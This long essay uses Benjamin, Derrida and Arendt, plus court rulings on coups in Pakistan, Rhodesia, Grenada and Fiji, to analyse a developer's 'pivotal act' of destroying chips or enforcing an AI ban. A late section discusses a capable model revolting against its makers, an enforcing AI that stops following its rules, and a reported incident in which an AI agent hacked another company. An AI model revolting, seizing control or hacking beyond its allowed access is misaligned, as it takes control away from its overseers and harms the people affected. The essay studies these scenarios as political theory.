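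The legal scholar Jacques de Ville, in *Jacques Derrida*, explains Derrida's argument through the English philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between describing something, as in "it is raining", and doing something by speaking, as in "I promise". The Declaration's statement that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" independent looks like a description, but it was also the act that made them independent. The signers needed it to be both, because they had a right to speak for a free people only if that people already existed, and the Declaration was creating it. Derrida concluded that they acquired the right to sign retroactively, since the people, once it existed, would turn out to have authorised them.

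Until they won the war, the signers of the Declaration of Independence were in a similar position to someone who signs a lease for a company she has not yet registered. If the company is formed and adopts the lease, everybody treats her signature as the company's. If not, the landlord may hold her personally liable. The signers could be executed for treason if they lost.

The philosopher Claude Evans objected that the colonists already had legislatures, which had sent the delegates. De Ville replies that this misunderstands Derrida's project, but the objection has some force. New York's delegates abstained from the vote for independence on 2 July 1776 because they had no instructions to support it. A week later New York's provincial congress approved the Declaration, so an organised body had first withheld its authority and then given it. Derrida is right that no single American people had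 authorised anybody, but the people of each of the thirteen colonies had ways of doing so, and that is enough for Arendt's account.

The convention wrote the Constitution's opening words, "We the People of the United States", before any of the people had approved the document. An earlier draft had listed all thirteen states by name, but the delegates could not know which states would ratify, so they removed the names. They were claiming an authorisation they hoped to receive, and refusals by five states would have shown the claim to be false.

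A developer that acted for humanity would be making the same kind of claim, and could fairly point out that Jefferson had no prior authority either. But Derrida's explanation of how such claims work covers bad founders as well as good ones. A dictator who stays in power long enough may also come to be called the father of the nation. It matters more whether the people a founder claims to speak for could have shown that he was wrong. Americans could have done so in 1788 by voting against ratification. After a pivotal act, the developer's machines would keep working whether or not anyone accepted its claim.

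In *Declarations of Independence*, the political theorist Bonnie Honig (1991) draws on both Arendt and Derrida. She thinks Arendt was careless in dismissing the Declaration's appeals to God and self-evident truth, as though the founders could have relied on promises alone. In her view, Derrida better understood that a founding needs some fixed ground and can never really have one. But Honig also thinks Arendt succeeded in describing a kind of authority that suits a democracy, because it depends on what citizens continue to do. If no founding is ever fully authorised, citizens have more reason to keep the power to amend what the founders did.

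A standing prohibition would have to meet that condition to gain authority, but its designer would have good reason not to let it, because careless or malicious people could also use any procedure for lifting the ban. The American founders took a similar risk, though the worst outcome for them was losing a republic.

### The people outside the promise

A mutual promise has to start with some idea of who is promising. Lukkari (2020), in *Hannah Arendt and the Glimmering Paradox of Constituent Power*, argues that Arendt takes that idea for granted. People can bind themselves as equals only after someone has settled who counts as an equal, and they cannot have settled that by promising. Whoever says "we" leaves some people out, may include others against their will, and commits people who are not yet born.

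The American founding left out a great many people. The census of 1790 counted about 3.9 million people, of whom nearly 700,000 were slaves. The Constitution counted each slave as three-fifths of a person when it allotted seats in the House, which gave extra representation to the states that held them, and it prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Hardly any women could vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions. The Declaration had called the Native nations "merciless Indian Savages", and in the peace treaty of 1783 Britain gave the United States land as far as the Mississippi without consulting the nations who lived there.

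Arendt's later work makes the difficulty worse. She argues there that the rule of masters over slaves rested on the masters' solidarity. The conventions in the slave states were partly meetings of such masters, who exercised power among themselves through discussion and promise. If she is right, the same organisation made their violence against the people they owned effective.

Arendt's contrast with France also depends on leaving out the war. Bernstein notes that she treats the War of Independence as a liberation that preceded the revolution proper, the creation of the new order. That separation is hard to maintain. Some 60,000 Americans loyal to the king went into exile, which meant that many of the people most likely to vote against the new order had left before the voting began. Arendt's own definition of revolution, as quoted in *On Revolution*, a Hannah Arendt Center article on Egypt's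 uprising, includes violence used "to constitute an altogether different form of government".

The contrast with France still holds, but in a weaker form. White men in thirteen states settled their constitution by argument and voting, and its opponents could have won. The French deputies never put their 1791 constitution to a comparable test. But the American founding was a promise among only some of the people it affected. It was imposed on the rest, and the promise gave the founders no right over them.

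Several AI developers or governments might agree freely to stop everyone else, and their agreement might give them real power in Arendt's sense. But if they disabled the computers of a country outside the agreement, they would still be using violence against it, and they would have to justify that violence by its results.

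## The general strike and the peace treaty: Benjamin on violence that founds, preserves or ends law

The German critic Walter Benjamin published "Critique of Violence" in 1921, after Germany had lost a war and been through a failed revolution. Unlike Arendt, who nearly fifty years later allowed people to defend violence by its results, Benjamin refused to start from results. He thought that defending a violent act by its purpose leaves open whether violence is ever an acceptable means.

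Arbital defines a pivotal act entirely by its results, so that definition is an extreme case of what Benjamin objected to. The comparisons with pivotal acts below are not Benjamin's.

### Means, ends and the word *Gewalt*

The essay's German title, *Zur Kritik der Gewalt*, has a broader meaning than the English one. Derrida (1992), in *Force of Law*, points out that *Gewalt* means violence but also legitimate power and public authority. Germans call the power to legislate *gesetzgebende Gewalt*, so the word applies to what a parliament does as well as to a mugging. An actor that melted every GPU without hurting anyone would certainly be using *Gewalt*, though an English speaker might hesitate to call this violence.

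Benjamin (trans. 1978) begins with two schools of legal thought. Natural lawyers ask whether an end is just, and if it is, they see no great problem in using force to reach it. Legal positivists ask whether the means are lawful, and trust lawful means to lead to just ends. Both assume that just ends and justified means go together. The usual argument for a pivotal act is a natural lawyer's, because it relies on the justice of keeping everyone alive.

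Benjamin sets aside whether the ends of violence are just and looks at what violence does to law. He says that all violence used as a means is either law-founding, which establishes a new legal order, or law-preserving, which upholds an existing one.

This helps him explain why states object so strongly to private force. European states forbid nearly all of it, and Benjamin suggests that they do so to protect the legal order itself. If they cared only about the aims of private force, they could ban only force with bad aims. Lichtenstein refines the point in *Sovereignty, Genealogy, and the Critique of State Violence*, arguing that states tolerate much lawbreaking but retaliate against what he calls "counter-law", a rule that competes with their own. A driver who speeds breaks the law, while a gang that sets its own speed limit and fines people for exceeding it is competing with the state.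 A developer that enforced a ban on AI would be in the gang's position, even if its rule were wiser than the state's.

### How a victory becomes law

Benjamin uses the peace ceremony at the end of a war to illustrate law-founding violence. He finds it striking that people hold such ceremonies even when the victor's control of the territory is secure. In 1871, for instance, German troops occupied Alsace, and France had no prospect of driving them out, but the two governments still signed a treaty ceding it. The treaty gave Germany a legal right to land it had until then held by force. Benjamin concludes that war can look like robbery and still tend to found law.

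Benjamin later describes the drawing of frontiers as the original case of lawmaking. The victor usually lets the loser live and even grants him rights, and the same frontier binds them both. Benjamin compares this to Anatole France's joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

A standing prohibition would draw a similar line between permitted and forbidden computation. Suppose that no country may link more than 1,000 advanced chips. The limit is the same for the United States and Malawi, but only the United States has much to lose by it. The limit might also bind the actor on paper. But if the actor already has the AI that the rule stops others from building, it gives up little, just as a rich man gives up little when the law forbids everyone to sleep under bridges. The actor could then invite governments to sign a treaty accepting the limit. On Benjamin's account,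 their signatures would turn the actor's victory into law, but would not show that they had been free to refuse.

Early frontiers were often unmarked, so people could cross them unwittingly and suffer for it. Benjamin reads the ancient Greeks' struggle for written law as a rebellion against this. A ban enforced by machines might bring the problem back. Its designers would have a reason to keep their criteria secret from anyone trying to evade the ban, so an engineer might learn that her prototype was prohibited only when the machines destroyed it.

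### The police of a forbidden technology

Law-founding violence has to prove itself by winning, and law-preserving violence may not be used for new ends. Benjamin thought the police escape both restrictions. They enforce the law, but they can also issue orders, and they step in "for security reasons" where the law is unclear. An officer who clears a square because a crowd might turn dangerous is enforcing public order and also making a rule that nobody may stand there.

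Anyone enforcing a ban on certain kinds of computation would constantly face unclear cases. Suppose the ban covers networked GPUs, and someone trains a model on 200,000 ordinary phones. The enforcers decide that linked phones count. Then a researcher finds a method that needs a tenth of the hardware, so they lower the limit. When she publishes it, they have to decide whether to suppress her paper. Each extension serves the purpose of the ban, but together they turn a rule about hardware into a rule about what people may write, without a vote by any legislature.

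Derrida argues that this mixing extends beyond the police. Whoever founds an order means it to last, so the founding includes a promise to preserve it, and each act of preserving founds the order again. In the earlier example of an actor who strikes every five years, it is hard to say whether the second strike preserves the ban or founds it again.

Benjamin also makes the odd claim that police are less corrosive under an absolute monarch than in a democracy. The monarch both makes and executes the law, and his police openly represent that power. Democratic police exercise a similar power without such a ruler behind them. A developer's enforcers would resemble the monarch's police and might be more open about their power, but most people would surely prefer police they can take to court.

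He also predicts that when the people preserving an order suppress their opponents, they gradually weaken the force that founded it, until a new or previously defeated group wins and founds another order, which decays in turn. Nollet (2025), in *Philosophy of History as a Critique of Violence*, calls this a "law of oscillation" and reads the essay as a philosophy of history. The pattern is too simple to be a reliable law, since some constitutions have survived for centuries by changing. It is more useful as a warning about a thirty-year ban, because a single successful evasion might cause the catastrophe that the ban was meant to prevent, leaving nobody to found the next order.

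### Two general strikes

Benjamin grants that stopping work can be a non-violent way to break off relations with an employer. But if the strikers are ready to return to the same job once the employer meets their terms, he calls the strike extortion. He thought the state had conceded the right to strike to prevent worse violence, since workers had earlier resorted to sabotage and burned factories. When every trade stops at once, the workers appeal to this right, and the government replies that it never meant the right to cover a general strike.

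Benjamin took his distinction between two kinds of general strike from Georges Sorel, a French theorist of revolutionary trade unionism. In a political general strike, politicians use the stoppage to take over the state and strengthen it. Power passes from one privileged group to another, and the workers "change their masters". In a proletarian general strike, the workers make no demands and have no programme for a new government. They mean to destroy state power, and will return to work only once it is wholly different and no longer enforced by the state.

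Benjamin calls the political strike law-founding and the proletarian strike anarchistic. He insists that the proletarian strike is non-violent even if its consequences are catastrophic, because he judges violence by its means and never by its effects. This is hard to accept, since he condemns a strike by German doctors as unscrupulous violence, although a general strike that cut off coal and transport would endanger patients too.

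Most versions of the pivotal act resemble the political strike. They transfer control over how the world builds AI from a few companies and governments to a single actor, and everyone else is then ruled by that actor instead.

Derrida remarked around 1990 that a general strike no longer needed crowds, since someone could cut the electricity in a few important places or put "a few efficient viruses into a well-chosen computer network". That comes close to describing a small pivotal act, but it leaves out an essential part of a strike, which is that strikers withdraw their own labour. Whittington (2018), in *Walter Benjamin's Zur Kritik der Gewalt*, adds that they often went hungry as a result, which Benjamin does not discuss. Someone who releases a virus stops other people's work instead, and those people suffer the consequences.

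Engineers could strike against dangerous AI. If nearly everyone able to build the most advanced systems walked out until governments signed a treaty, that would be a political strike. Refusing ever to do that work again would be closer to a proletarian strike. Either would be much less reliable than melting the chips, because companies could train replacements and some engineers would stay at work. But the organisers would have to persuade their colleagues, and they wouldn't destroy anyone's property.

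### Niobe and Korah

Benjamin next asks whether any violence is free of this connection with law. He contrasts mythic violence, which he sees as the origin of all legal violence, with divine violence, which destroys law. He illustrates each with an old story.

In the Greek myth, Niobe boasts that she has more children than the goddess Leto. Leto's children, Apollo and Artemis, kill all of Niobe's, and she turns to stone in her grief. Benjamin argues that the killing establishes law rather than punishing a breach of it, because no law had forbidden the boast. The gods leave Niobe alive to mark the boundary between themselves and humans.

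In the Book of Numbers, Korah leads a rebellion against Moses, and the earth opens and swallows the rebels. Benjamin says God strikes them without threat or bloodshed and sets up no boundary. In the biblical text, however, Moses warns the bystanders to move away. For Benjamin, mythic violence brings guilt, while divine violence expiates it. He calls mythic violence power over mere life for its own sake, and divine violence power over life "for the sake of the living".

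Korah is an awkward example of violence that destroys law, because his death shows that violence can decide who rules even when no law is announced. He had complained that Moses and Aaron had set themselves above everyone else, and his death left them in charge.

Bloodlessness is also a poor sign of purity. Derrida found Benjamin's stress on it troubling in view of the Nazis' "final solution". Wohlfarth, in *Walter Benjamin and the Red Army Faction, Part 2*, objects that Derrida gives no evidence for a parallel with the gas chambers. Wohlfarth is right that the parallel does not establish what Benjamin meant in 1921, but there is reason to worry about the stress on bloodlessness even without it. An actor that melted computer chips might shed no blood, yet people might die because a hospital or a water company had lost its computers.

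### Whether destroying the chips once founds anything

One-off destruction followed by withdrawal is the hardest version to classify. The actor would claim no office, publish no rule and require nobody's obedience the next day. The act would end the race in which each laboratory builds because the others are building, without winning it. Since it would set up no rival rule, it would not be counter-law in Lichtenstein's sense. Benjamin also would not accept the economic damage as proof that it was violent. So far it looks more like Korah's fate than Niobe's.

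But the actor would be using the destruction as a means. It would burn the chips so that humanity might survive, and would choose another method if it found a better one. Benjamin says that divine violence is not a means. He compares it to an everyday burst of anger, which a person does not plan for a purpose, whereas a pivotal act would take years of planning.

A defender could answer that the proletarian strike has a purpose too. Benjamin still calls it a "pure means," apparently because the strikers do not force anyone to grant them something. They stop upholding the state, and in his view this is already the change they want. The equivalent for a developer would be to shut down its own AI project for good, but its rivals could carry on.

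The burnt-out data centres would also remain as a threat, like Niobe's stone. Investors who feared another strike would be living under a rule, written or not. If the actor removed that fear by destroying its own AI, it would have founded no law, but its rivals could rebuild.

The effect could outlast the threat if researchers used the delay to make AI safe, or if governments used it to agree on a ban, in which case the governments would be founding the law.

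A single strike could in principle found no law. It still would not be divine violence in Benjamin's sense, because it would leave every state standing, and he hoped for the end of state power altogether. He also says that violence used as a means loses all validity if it neither founds nor preserves law, so on his terms such a strike would be large-scale sabotage with no validity.

### Why no actor can claim divine violence

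At the end of the essay, Benjamin says that people neither can nor urgently need to decide when pure violence has occurred in a particular case. They can recognise mythic violence with certainty, but not divine violence, "unless it be in incomparable effects", because its power to expiate is invisible to them.

Survival alone would not show that a pivotal act had saved the human race, since people would also be alive if the danger had never been real. This is a problem for any defender of pivotal acts who invokes that exception on the grounds that humanity's survival would be an incomparable effect.

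The title of Wohlfarth's study refers to the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group. He asks what would stop revolutionary leaders from declaring themselves God's agents, and finds the answer in another short text by Benjamin, probably from the same period. In it, Benjamin denies that theocracy has any political meaning and says that the kingdom of God cannot be a goal of politics. This rules out a leader's claim to act for God in theory, but is unlikely to stop a fanatic in practice.

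Benjamin also spoke of an individual's right to use force. *Walter Benjamin and the Red Army Faction, Part 3* describes it as a right to use force to dismantle the law, and doubts that it is really a right. Even if it is, a private developer could not use it to defend a ban, because a ban is law of the kind that the individual would be dismantling.

Benjamin's remarks on the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" may offer the developer a little more. He treats it as a guideline that people or communities must wrestle with in solitude and, in exceptional cases, may take responsibility for ignoring. Whittington, who largely agrees with the philosopher Judith Butler here, reads the commandment as a question that people must face before they act. A developer might face the question honestly and decide to burn the GPUs, though it would be strange to decide something for eight billion people in solitude.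 The developer would then bear the responsibility and could not pass it on to God, history or the human race.

### Derrida on how a founding becomes readable

Derrida's lecture explains why people find it hard to judge a founding while it is happening. The old law forbids what the founders do, but they reject its authority, and the new law does not exist yet. He therefore says that the founding moment is neither legal nor illegal. If the founders succeed, the order they create supplies the concepts and the official history through which people later understand the violence, and that history usually presents it as necessary. Derrida adds that people may not know for generations whether a founding has succeeded.

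He had found a similar circle in the Declaration of Independence, but in that case the losing side could give its own account. Loyalists published their grievances in London, and historians can still compare them with Jefferson's.

After a pivotal act, the losing side might have much less evidence to offer. The best evidence on whether the danger was real would be the rival systems, and the act would have stopped anyone from building or running them. The actor would hold most of the remaining evidence, including its own forecasts and its AI's assessment of its competitors. Schoolchildren might be taught that the act saved the world, and this might be true, but they would have no good way to check. The actor could make checking easier by giving its evidence to independent experts before acting and preserving copies of the rival systems where outsiders could study them safely.

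Derrida separates law from justice and argues that people can always take a legal order apart and improve it, because its foundation is never secure. He does not conclude that all foundings are equally good.

### Agamben and a power that only undoes

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben built much of his political theory on Benjamin's essay. In *State of Exception*, he reads Schmitt's theory of sovereignty as a reply to that essay. Benjamin had described violence outside the law, and Schmitt tried to bring it back inside by letting the sovereign decide on the exception. Agamben takes Benjamin's side because he thinks modern governments have made the exception a normal way of ruling.

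Agamben later used the term "destituent power" for what Benjamin saw in the proletarian strike, a power that would depose law without replacing it. Constituent power destroys one legal order to make another, so it continues the cycle of founding and overthrowing law. A defender of one-off destruction would probably like Agamben's term, since it seems to describe an actor that disables something and then leaves.

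Agamben's idea fits a pivotal act badly, though. He has in mind people who make an institution inoperative by ceasing to live by it, which a single actor cannot do on everyone's behalf. The actor also wants states to go on governing, only without dangerous AI. Wohlfarth complains that Agamben says no more than Benjamin did about how people would reach a world without law. This matters because something would have to keep dangerous AI from returning, and neither philosopher explains what could do that without law.

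### Honneth's criticism and the replies

The German social philosopher Axel Honneth thinks Benjamin proves far less than he claims. According to Whittington, Honneth objects that Benjamin generalizes from his impressions of police abuse to every constitutional state, and never considers the possibility of democratic control. Honneth is also uneasy about Benjamin's contempt for parliaments, which he finds astonishingly close to Schmitt's.

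Whittington replies that Benjamin had good reason for his suspicions. The communist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht were murdered in January 1919, and the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert tolerated the Freikorps, right-wing paramilitaries. She adds later cases from established democracies, including the prisoners at Guantánamo and the wrongful conviction of the Birmingham Six in Britain.

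Her cases show that such abuse is common, but not that it is inevitable. One of them even supports Honneth's position. After riots in 1981, the British parliament belatedly exercised democratic control over the police by passing the Police and Criminal Evidence Act of 1984, whose codes protect suspects from abuse.

Benjamin traces all law to violence. He says that even a freely made contract rests on it, because each party may resort to force if the other breaks the agreement. A developer could argue that its ban would therefore be no worse than any treaty or constitution. Honneth's objection also works against this argument, because he can reply that courts and elections make a real difference to how people experience force. The developer's enforcers would answer to neither, so Benjamin's description of the police would fit them better than it fits the police of a working democracy.

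Lichtenstein reports that Honneth also calls the essay theocratic, because its only alternative to legal violence seems to depend on God. Lichtenstein replaces this appeal to God with an appeal to history, using Michel Foucault's research on how the French state took control of justice from feudal institutions to show that justice has not always belonged to the state. With this change, readers can keep Benjamin's account of treaties and police, which is all the argument about a standing prohibition requires, without believing in divine violence.

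### An AI company's constitution as law-founding violence

The 2026 essay in Naked Punch applies Benjamin to Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the January 2026 version as a 79-page text, far longer than the 2023 list of principles, which drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

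The Naked Punch essay applies Benjamin's remark about frontiers to AI constitutions, arguing that they mark a frontier between human ends and the models' ends and guarantee human power over the models. Such a constitution cannot justify the act of imposing it, so any justification has to come afterwards. The essay concludes that the order a constitution imposes is as fragile as a state's, and that a sufficiently capable model might revolt. It identifies such a revolt with divine violence, and mentions the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company.

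The comparison with law-founding is strongest on who holds the power. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* notes that Anthropic writes the document, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it tomorrow. Benjamin disliked the same combination of making and preserving law in the police. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, think that the language of constitutions risks obscuring where power and accountability lie. The word "violence" is also a strained description of the process, unless the model is a subject that someone can wrong. Naked Punch's argument depends on that possibility but does not establish it.

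The essay is less convincing about revolt. An AI that overthrew its makers and then governed them would be founding law, and Benjamin calls violence that founds law mythic. An AI that broke into a company's computers and took what it wanted would be closer to what he calls predatory violence, since it would have set no rule for anybody. Benjamin also warns that nobody can identify divine violence with certainty, so nobody could be sure that a revolt was divine.

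Only part of this carries over to pivotal acts. Under a standing prohibition, a stronger party would also draw a frontier, police it and change it at will. But the prohibition would bind people who already have their own laws and can plainly be wronged, so calling it law-founding violence requires no theory about the minds of machines. The essay's concern about revolt carries over more directly. If a developer used an AI to enforce its ban, the developer would rule the AI through one set of rules and everyone else through another. If the AI stopped following the rules set for it, it would still control the machines that enforce the ban, and the developer would then be subject to the ban like everyone else.

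## Court rulings on successful coups: when force becomes law

In Benjamin's account, a victor turns conquest into law by having the loser sign a treaty. An officer who seizes power in his own country has no foreign government to sign with, so he often depends on judges instead. Eventually a prisoner or a taxpayer asks a court whether the new ruler's decrees are law, and the judges must choose which constitution to apply. Courts in Pakistan, Rhodesia, Grenada and Fiji faced this question between 1958 and 2001.

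### Kelsen's basic norm

Many of these judges started from Kelsen's idea that a legal system rests on a "basic norm", which nobody enacted and lawyers can only presuppose. This norm is that people ought to behave as the country's first constitution prescribes. Presupposing it distinguishes a tax collector's demand for money from a robber's, even though both can hurt someone who refuses.

A successful revolution replaces the basic norm, which a lawful amendment leaves in place. Kelsen imagined republicans overthrowing a king. If people and officials then follow the republic's rules, lawyers will presuppose a new basic norm, and even the king's old marriage laws will get their validity from the republic. If the uprising fails, the same acts are treason. Kelsen required the new rules to be "by and large effective", meaning that officials apply them and people mostly obey. Lawyers call this requirement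 the doctrine of effectiveness. Kelsen treated effectiveness as a condition of validity and not the reason for it, much as a president has to be alive to hold office but does not hold it because she is alive.

Kelsen also kept law strictly apart from morality. As a result, according to Rasool (2019) in *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm*, his theory does not evaluate how a new legal system came about. Under this theory, a general who seizes power makes law if people obey him, whether he used violence or met no resistance.

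### Pakistan, 1958: a coup twenty days old

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's constitution and imposed martial law under General Ayub Khan. He then ordered that the country's other laws stay in force. A murder case, *Pakistan v Dosso* (1958), tested his authority in the Supreme Court. An official had sent the accused to a council of elders under a regulation for the frontier districts, and the elders had found them guilty. The High Court had set the result aside because the constitution guaranteed equality before the law, and the state appealed.

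The Supreme Court heard the appeal on the sixth day after the coup, according to Frontline, and gave judgment on 27 October. Chief Justice Muhammad Munir reasoned that an abrupt political change outside the constitution is a revolution, and that a successful revolution destroys the old legal order. The essential test of success was "the efficacy of the change". He found that Mirza had succeeded, so Mirza's order was now the law. It did not include the old constitution's promise of equality, so Dosso lost that right.

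Twenty days is very little time to learn whether people by and large obey a new order. The Supreme Court also made the regime more effective by accepting it, so its ruling affected the very thing it was assessing. Within about a day, Ayub Khan removed Mirza, whom Munir had just recognised as the country's lawmaker, and sent him into exile. The new order survived under Ayub, so Munir's forecast was partly right.

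### Rhodesia, 1965 to 1968: many judges and one detention

Rhodesia was a British colony governed by its small white minority. On 11 November 1965 the prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Five days earlier his government had detained Daniel Madzimbamuto without trial, under emergency powers that were lawful at the time. Those powers expired on 4 February 1966, and nobody in Rhodesia could lawfully renew them because Britain had dismissed Smith's ministers and suspended the legislature. Smith's government renewed them anyway, and Madzimbamuto's wife challenged his detention.

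The judges disagreed widely as the case went through two Rhodesian courts and then to the Privy Council in London, the colony's final court of appeal.

| Judges | Was Smith's government lawful? | Could it lawfully detain people? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Goldin, first court | No | Yes, from necessity |
| Beadle and Jarvis, appeal court | Not quite yet, but it was in full control | Yes, as far as the old government could have |
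| Quénet and Macdonald, appeal court | Yes, inside Rhodesia | Yes |
| Fieldsend, appeal court | No | Yes, from necessity |
| Lord Reid and three others, Privy Council | No | No |
| Lord Pearce, Privy Council | No | Yes, from necessity |

Quénet and Macdonald recognised a new legal order, as Munir had done. Hahlo, in *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution*, defends this approach for judges who sit in territory the usurper controls. A Rhodesian farmer attacked by robbers got help from Smith's police and could expect none from Britain, 5,000 miles away. Hahlo argues that a judge's task is to apply the existing law, and that a judge who cannot bear to do so may resign, as Fieldsend later did.

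The judges who relied on necessity excused only particular acts of a government that they still considered unlawful. The United States Supreme Court had done the same after the Civil War, when it upheld marriages, contracts and criminal convictions from the rebel states but rejected measures that promoted the rebellion. The seventeenth-century jurist Grotius had justified this approach by arguing that a lawful ruler would rather have his people obey a usurper's everyday rules than live with no rules at all. Lord Pearce required that the act be reasonably necessary for the ordinary running of the state, that it not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and that it not directly help the usurper. He thought the detention met all three conditions, which is hard to believe given that the regime was locking up its opponents.

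Lord Reid and the majority refused to recognize the regime or excuse its acts. The British Parliament had declared the regime's laws void, and in their view no principle of necessity could override Parliament. Lord Reid accepted that many lawful governments had begun as coups. But Britain was still trying to regain control of Rhodesia, and nobody could be certain that it would fail.

The Privy Council's ruling was the clearest answer and the least effective. A news report from August 1968, *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma*, describes the High Court suspending all its criminal cases while it worked out what to do. The Rhodesian appeal court then decided that the 1965 constitution was the only valid one and that the Privy Council's ruling did not bind it. Smith stayed in office until 1979. The strictness also harmed ordinary people. *De Facto Officials and Usurpers* discusses *Adams v Adams*,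 in which a British court refused to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had been appointed after the declaration of independence. Hahlo had found such a refusal difficult to imagine.

### Pakistan again, and Grenada: ruling on regimes that had fallen

Pakistan's Supreme Court overruled *Dosso* on 20 April 1972 in *Miss Asma Jilani Versus The Government of the Punjab and Another* (1972). General Yahya Khan had taken power in 1969, when Ayub fell, and had resigned in December 1971 after Pakistan lost a war and half the country. The authorities were still using martial law to detain people. Asma Jilani challenged her father's detention, and Zarina Gauhar challenged her husband's.

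Chief Justice Hamoodur Rahman held that Munir had misused Kelsen, who had offered a theory of how lawyers think about legal systems, not a rule that anyone who grabs power acquires the right to make law. The court refused to recognise Yahya Khan's regime, called him a usurper, and held the detentions unlawful. It still condoned some of his government's acts, including those needed for the orderly running of the state, because otherwise nearly three years of routine decisions would have had no legal basis.

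The reasoning is much better than Munir's, but the court took little risk in adopting it. Yahya had been out of power for four months, and his civilian successor, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had already arranged to end martial law the day after the ruling. When General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in 1977, the same court upheld the coup on grounds of necessity and even allowed Zia to amend the constitution.

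In Grenada, Maurice Bishop's revolutionary government seized power in March 1979, suspended the constitution and set up its own courts. In October 1983 soldiers killed Bishop and some of his ministers, and American and Caribbean troops invaded six days later. The people accused of the murders argued that no court could try them, because an illegal revolution had created the High Court.

The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Mitchell v Director of Public Prosecutions* in 1985. As *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'* summarises it, the judges found the High Court unconstitutional but valid for the time being from necessity. Otherwise the country would have had nobody to try a murder. The president of the court, Haynes, also asked what it would take for a revolutionary government to become lawful, and set four conditions, which the Court of Appeal of Fiji's *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001)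 quotes in full:

- the government is firmly established and has no rival;
- people by and large obey it;
- they obey because they accept and support it, and not from fear or mere submission to force;
- it does not appear to be oppressive and undemocratic.

The first two conditions are roughly Kelsen's. Haynes added the others because armed men can meet the first two by frightening people, and he did not want ambitious officers to think that holding power for a few years would make them lawful. He asked for specific facts that would let a court infer popular support, such as a majority in an election or referendum. He found the proof insufficient for Bishop's government. His colleague Liverpool disagreed and thought it had become lawful before it fell. *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity*, an essay on the case, calls the whole decision "deeply flawed", partly because the judges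 misunderstood how necessity was relevant.

### Fiji, 2001: a government that could not prove acceptance

On 19 May 2000 George Speight and a group of armed men stormed Fiji's parliament and took the prime minister, Mahendra Chaudhry, hostage along with much of his cabinet. Ten days later the head of the armed forces, Commodore Frank Bainimarama, took control to restore order and announced that he was abrogating the 1997 constitution. In July he handed power to an interim civilian government. Chandrika Prasad, a private citizen, asked the High Court to declare that the constitution was still in force. He won, and the interim government appealed.

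Fiji's interim government first relied on necessity. The Court of Appeal of Fiji agreed that the hostage crisis had justified emergency measures, even ones the constitution did not provide for. If Bainimarama had freed the hostages, restored order and then returned to the constitution, the court could have upheld what he did. But necessity excuses only temporary action, so it could not justify abolishing the constitution.

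The government then claimed to have founded a new legal order. The court required the government to prove this to a high standard and adopted most of Haynes's test. It doubted his fourth condition because, as the legal scholar F. M. Brookfield had argued, whether a regime is oppressive bears on its legitimacy, not its legality.

Chaudhry's coalition had raised no army, but the judges decided that it was a rival government because it was willing to return to office and said it still had the support of at least 44 of the 71 members of the lower house. To prove that people accepted it, the regime showed that offices were open and officials were at their desks. The court thought this proved very little, because tax and land registry staff had worked normally throughout the coup and most people would hardly have noticed a change in their daily lives. Bainimarama also swore that most people accepted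 the new government, but he offered no facts to support this.

Prasad's side filed five volumes of evidence that people did not accept the regime, including statements from trade unions, religious bodies, women's groups and lawyers. Witnesses also explained why there had been so few protests. The authorities had withdrawn the permit for a peace rally less than 48 hours before it was due to start, and had forbidden civil servants to wear blue in support of democracy. The old constitution, by contrast, had passed both houses unanimously after a commission had heard hundreds of submissions. On 1 March 2001 the court held that the government had failed to prove acquiescence and that the constitution remained in force. It recognised Lord Pearce's principle, so the regime's routine acts could still stand.

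*Landmark and Limitations* (IACL-AIDC Blog, 2019) observes that the interim government largely accepted the ruling. A lecture on the case is titled *the case that stopped a coup*, which is only partly accurate. Although the constitution was restored, Chaudhry did not return to office. The president dissolved parliament, and the interim prime minister stayed on and won the next election. Bainimarama carried out another coup in 2006. When the Court of Appeal ruled against him in April 2009, the president abrogated the constitution the next day and dismissed every judge in the country.

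### Whether judges simply ratify power

This record gives sceptics plenty of evidence. Munir recognised a ruler who had been in power for less than three weeks, and the Rhodesian judges accepted Smith's government within three years. Lesotho's courts went further, upholding two successive governments that had taken power by force. In a case about a 1986 coup, the High Court noted the jubilation in the streets and held the new government lawful. Soldiers overthrew that government four years later, and the courts held its replacement lawful too. One of the Lesotho judges remarked that nobody could reconcile Haynes's extra conditions with the facts of history. Another, Chief Justice Cullinan, thought that people who obey unwillingly only need longer to form the habit of obedience, after which the court must recognise the regime.

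Some lawyers regard this as unavoidable. Hahlo quotes Roger Taney, a nineteenth-century American chief justice, who argued that a court which found its government displaced would cease to be a court, and its judges would become private citizens. Fieldsend gave the best reply while he was still a Rhodesian judge. He wrote that nothing would encourage instability more than for revolutionaries to know that judges would fully support them if they succeeded. A judgment might not stop a usurper, but for a court to give way because it expects to fail is "merely to acquiesce in illegality".

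The later cases show that judges can require more than control before they accept a regime as lawful, and in Fiji they did so successfully while the regime was still in office. The rulings against Yahya Khan and on Bishop's government, by contrast, came after both had fallen, and Smith ignored the ruling from London. Even in Fiji, the interim government had left the court in place, brought the appeal itself and promised to work for a return to constitutional rule if it lost. The added conditions seem to restrain rulers who are already willing to accept restraint, and Bainimarama's side was unwilling in 2009.

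### The Grenada conditions and a standing prohibition

Haynes's conditions can help identify when people would owe obedience to a developer's ban as law. He was writing about a government that runs a whole country, though, and none of these judges had anything like a pivotal act in mind. Suppose the developer's machines destroy a company's servers in Nairobi. The company sues in a Kenyan court, and the developer replies that its ban has become part of Kenyan law.

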